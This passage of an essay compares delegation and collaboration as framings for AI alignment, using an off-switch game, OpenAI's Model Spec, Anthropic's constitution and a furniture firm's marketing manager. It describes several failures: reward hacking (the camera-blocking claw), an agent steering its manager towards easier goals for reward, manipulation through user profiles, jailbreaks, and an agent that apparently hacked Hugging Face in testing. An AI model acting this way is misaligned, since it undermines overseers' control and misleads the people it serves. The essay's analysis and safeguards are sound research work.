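Switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the manager decides, but she is wrong one time in five, whichever way the truth lies. She therefore allows a good action 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times (-2) = 0.32.$$

Waiting is the agent's best choice, even though the manager makes mistakes, because she knows something the agent doesn't. If the agent were certain that the action was worth 1, acting at once would give it 1 and waiting would give it only 0.8, since she would wrongly stop it one time in five.

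Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the action is good. Acting is worth $3p - 2$ and waiting is worth $1.2p - 0.4$, so waiting is best when $p$ is between 1/3 and 8/9. If the manager were wrong only one time in twenty, the upper limit would rise to about 0.97, so an agent has more reason to defer to people who judge well.

Uncertainty thus gives the agent a reason to accept correction without a separate rule about obedience. But this protection fails when the agent is confident and wrong. If it is certain about a group of actions of which only 60 per cent are good, it acts on all of them and gets −0.2 on average, when waiting would have brought 0.32. With these payoffs, a fixed rule to wait for the manager does better than the agent's own judgement unless more than eight in nine of the actions it is certain about are good. A developer who can't establish that the share is this high has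 a good reason to add the rule, which lowers the average payoff by at most 0.2 per action.

The game also leaves out persuasion. In it, the manager's decision depends only on what the action is worth to her and on her own mistakes. An agent that could influence her might wait for permission every time and still get the decision it wants.

### What two developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. A previous version, *Model Spec* (2025), had models follow a "chain of command", which ranks the sources of instructions. The revision OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* keeps the chain of command and organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent.

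The distribution of authority comes from the delegation framing. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the work within both. OpenAI doesn't want models to pursue even its own mission independently. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that models should follow the chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result.

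Other parts are closer to collaboration. A model helping someone compare job offers may assume she still wants the predictable hours she mentioned earlier, but it should tell her it is assuming this and let her correct it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), quotes a passage on two opposite mistakes. A model that follows only the literal words fails in cases nobody anticipated, and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants takes the decision away from her. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he might regret it, but it should not act as if he had already changed his mind.

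According to Mowshowitz, a section of the revised Spec says the model should flag any disagreement with people's decisions but leave them in control, supporting oversight, correction and shutdown. He regrets that the revision makes the duty to control side effects a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. According to one of the models he consulted, this change makes little practical difference.

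The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models places more weight on the model's own values and judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document. The constitution still contains a good deal of delegation. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build on it and users, with different degrees of trust, and a few hard limits hold whatever anyone asks. If its other ethical judgements conflict with the requirement not to undermine human oversight, the requirement takes priority. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not deceive people, sabotage the work or resist shutdown. This is very close to Tallinn and Ngo's one-sided principle.

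The constitution also covers Anthropic's side of the collaboration. Anthropic says it will explain its reasoning to Claude, seek Claude's feedback and extend its autonomy as trust grows. Both companies thus combine a delegate's limits with a partner's freedom to question the goal. These documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

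### Objections to collaboration

**Collaboration blurs responsibility.** When the manager and the agent agreed to send lapsed customers a leaflet, the agent had raised the question and estimated the cost, and the manager had changed the cut-off. If the leaflet loses money, she could say it was the agent's idea. The agent can't be held responsible, so nobody would be, which is worse than a bad order from someone who is responsible for it.

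The best reply is that contributing to a decision differs from making it. A surgeon who takes advice from a colleague is still responsible for the operation. If the firm records who proposed the leaflet, who approved it and what she knew at the time, it can hold the right person responsible. Delegation needs such a record too, because an agent that works alone for twelve hours makes many choices that nobody approved individually. The reply is weaker if the manager approves so many suggestions that she no longer considers them, because the record then identifies someone to blame but doesn't show that anyone exercised judgement.

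**The agent may shape the goals it is meant to learn.** Tallinn and Ngo quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that a robot and the person rewarding it are part of the same environment, so the robot can earn more reward by changing the person. They also describe an experiment in which people rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. An AI could also earn reward by changing what people want.

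Suppose a manager wants to win back lapsed customers, and an agent working on that goal would satisfy her 60 per cent of the time. If the agent talks her into sending a general newsletter instead, it would satisfy her 95 per cent of the time. If developers reward the agent when she is satisfied at the end, steering her towards the easier goal raises its chance of reward by 35 percentage points, even if winning back customers matters more to the firm. This problem doesn't arise in the standard assistance game, because the person's goal never changes.

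Developers could score the agent only against the goal she stated at the beginning. That removes the incentive, but it also gives the agent no credit for a question that leads her to a better goal. As a compromise, they could ask her again some weeks later, when she knows how the newsletter did and the agent is no longer in the conversation. They could also have one agent help her choose a goal and another carry it out, and not reward the first for how easily the second meets the goal. None of this fully solves the problem, since a lasting change in what she wants would also show up in her later answer.

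Delegation reduces the opportunity for such steering but doesn't remove it. Herd proposes making an agent value future instructions, which could give it a reason to push people into giving convenient ones. He suggests further instructions to prevent that. Any agent that people reward for apparent success has some incentive to look successful even when it isn't.

**Profiles make manipulation easier.** A good model of the marketing manager includes which columns she skips and which topics she considers settled. The agent needs this information to point out what she would otherwise miss, but it could also use it to keep her from noticing something. The company behind the agent may have interests of its own. Chen and colleagues cite Marijn Sax's argument that health apps can use personalization to steer people's behavior for the provider's benefit.

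Chen and colleagues reply that dialogue can be safer than silent data collection. Manipulation works partly by bypassing a person's reasoning, whereas an agent that asks about her values engages that reasoning openly and lets her choose how much to reveal. OpenAI's revised Spec also limits how models use personal information. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), a user who has described himself as a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless he explicitly asks for a partisan view. If a user has confided that she is pregnant, an email to her colleagues about changing restaurants should mention only dietary restrictions.

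A small profile may also be less of a limitation than it seems. Jo and colleagues point out that personalisation has little information to use when people take on unfamiliar tasks, which is where an agent is most likely to misunderstand their goals. The agent could therefore keep only what recurring work needs, in a form the person can read and delete. This protects the person from an agent that uses its knowledge carelessly, but does little against a provider that wants to exploit them, which is a matter for law and outside inspection.

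**Agents may treat inferred intent as permission.** The better an agent understands what someone wants, the more often it will notice useful things to do that nobody asked for. Herd's employee is right that her boss wants a holiday, but she would still be wrong to cancel his appointments.

The reply is to let inference guide the choice among permitted actions without letting it enlarge the set. If $A$ is the set of actions the person has permitted, the agent chooses

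$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A}\ \mathbb{E}[\text{value to her of } a \mid \text{what the agent has inferred}].$$

Inference affects the expected value, but only the person can add to $A$. OpenAI has a similar rule. In an example that Clubic describes, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

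However, nobody can list every permitted action, so the agent must infer what belongs in $A$ too. Tallinn and Ngo rely on such inference when they let context determine the scope of a task. Whether an agent needs explicit permission should probably depend on the action's consequences. It can infer permission to open a related spreadsheet, but needs explicit permission to spend money, contact outsiders, delete records or give itself more access.

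### Objections to delegation

**Instructions are incomplete.** The request to clean up the customer list didn't mention people who order by post, and no request covers everything. Defenders of delegation reply that a good delegate follows what the person means. But working out what she means requires knowing something about what she values, which is part of the difficult problem that instruction-following was supposed to avoid.

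A delegate still needs to understand a person's values, but only well enough to interpret one task. The person can add detail or answer questions whenever the delegate is unsure, and its errors tend to be limited to that task. An agent that acts on its own theory of her values, by contrast, needs that theory to be right across everything it might do. This argument for delegation assumes that the delegate notices when it is unsure and that somebody is available to ask.

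**A delegate may obey foolish or cruel instructions.** Herd counts this among the main problems with his own proposal. The best reply is that a deferential agent can always stop when told to and still refuse to start some things. A refusal leaves the situation roughly as it was, and people can overrule or replace the agent, whereas an agent that takes action against their orders leaves them with less control.

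Jailbreaks can get around refusal, and Herd worries that training a model both to obey and to refuse makes its long-run behavior harder to predict. An agent could also do harm by refusing at a critical moment. Collaboration isn't an easy solution, because an agent that works closely with a malicious person on his goals may help him more effectively than one that only takes orders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach is more promising here, because norms that other people have agreed on don't depend on the user's good intentions.

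Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI tries to do what a person wants, but it has little to aim at if she hasn't decided what she wants. Jo and colleagues argue that people in this position often give an instruction anyway, partly because a single text box encourages it and partly because unlimited prompts on a subscription make a quick attempt seem free.

A defender of delegation can answer that she should delegate the exploration. She can tell the agent, "Show me three purposes this mailing could serve and what each would cost, and don't write anything yet." An aligned delegate will do that well. But this works only for people who realise they are undecided. Otherwise, the agent has to notice that a confident instruction leaves a question open, and raise it without being asked. A developer can require this in every task with a standing instruction, as OpenAI does when it asks models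 to raise consequences a user may have overlooked. A delegate that follows such an instruction is already doing much of what the collaboration framing requires.

### Why the scope of authority must be explicit

Before revising the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. CNA describes the case as a sign that advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing the goals they were given. Good behavior in earlier tests doesn't rule this out, because a new version of a model may behave differently, and so may the same model in an unfamiliar situation.

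An agent that exceeds its scope is a problem under both framings. In delegation, it is doing something nobody delegated, and in collaboration, it is acting on a decision the partners never made together, however well it understands their shared goal. Greater capability may even make the problem worse, because a more capable agent finds more ways to reach the goal, including some outside its scope.

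Testers can count an agent's violations only if they know the limits of its authority. Writing those limits down gives testers a standard to check against, though it doesn't make the agent respect them. If the manager tells an agent to "sort out the late deliveries" and it cancels a supplier's contract, she can't tell whether it exceeded its authority or interpreted her instruction broadly. If she has written that it may contact suppliers but not change contracts, the cancellation is plainly a violation, and she can report it to the developer. Ordinary software can also help enforce explicit limits. If the agent's account can't edit contracts, the agent can't use it to change them, whatever it infers about her wishes.

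### Open goals inside fixed limits

Developers can combine the two framings by keeping the goal open to discussion while fixing what the agent may do to reach it. In a small example from OpenAI's Spec, a model booking a business trip to London must first propose clear limits of $4,000 and 24 hours for the user to agree to. Once the user agrees, the model must not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

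The harder design question is how people should change a limit. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the model to keep him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later orders a chocolate cake, the model asks whether he wants to make an exception, and it places the order if he says yes. It doesn't ask when he orders cupcakes for his child's class, because the rule was about impulses. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making an override take real effort. The simple question seems enough for a cake, but his suggestion looks right for a company's payment limit, because the user may be tired, in a hurry, or swayed by a persuasive agent when asked.

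Suppose the furniture firm's marketing manager plans an autumn sale with an agent. Either of them may suggest changes to the sale's purpose, products or wording. The agent may spend up to £3,000, offer discounts of up to 20 per cent, and contact customers only after the manager has approved the text. She can change these limits on a settings page that the agent can't edit, but not by agreeing to something in the chat.

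In the second week, the agent suggests using the sale to clear old stock instead of attracting new customers. She agrees, and the goal changes. The agent then finds a £3,400 advertising slot that would probably pay for itself, and tells her about it without booking it. If she wants the slot, she has to raise the limit on the settings page. This takes a minute and makes her less likely to approve the extra spending without noticing. The page also keeps a history of changes. If most of the changes over a year loosen a limit and follow a suggestion from the agent, she should look at how the agent is persuading her.

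This arrangement answers several of the objections, but it has drawbacks. If the manager is away, the agent will miss the advertising slot, just as the agent in the off-switch game loses value when it waits for approval before taking a good action. The limits can also be wrong. A 20 per cent cap on discounts that made sense for attracting new customers may be too low for clearing old sofas. Whenever the goal changes, the agent should therefore tell the manager which limits may not suit the new goal, and keep to every limit until she changes it.
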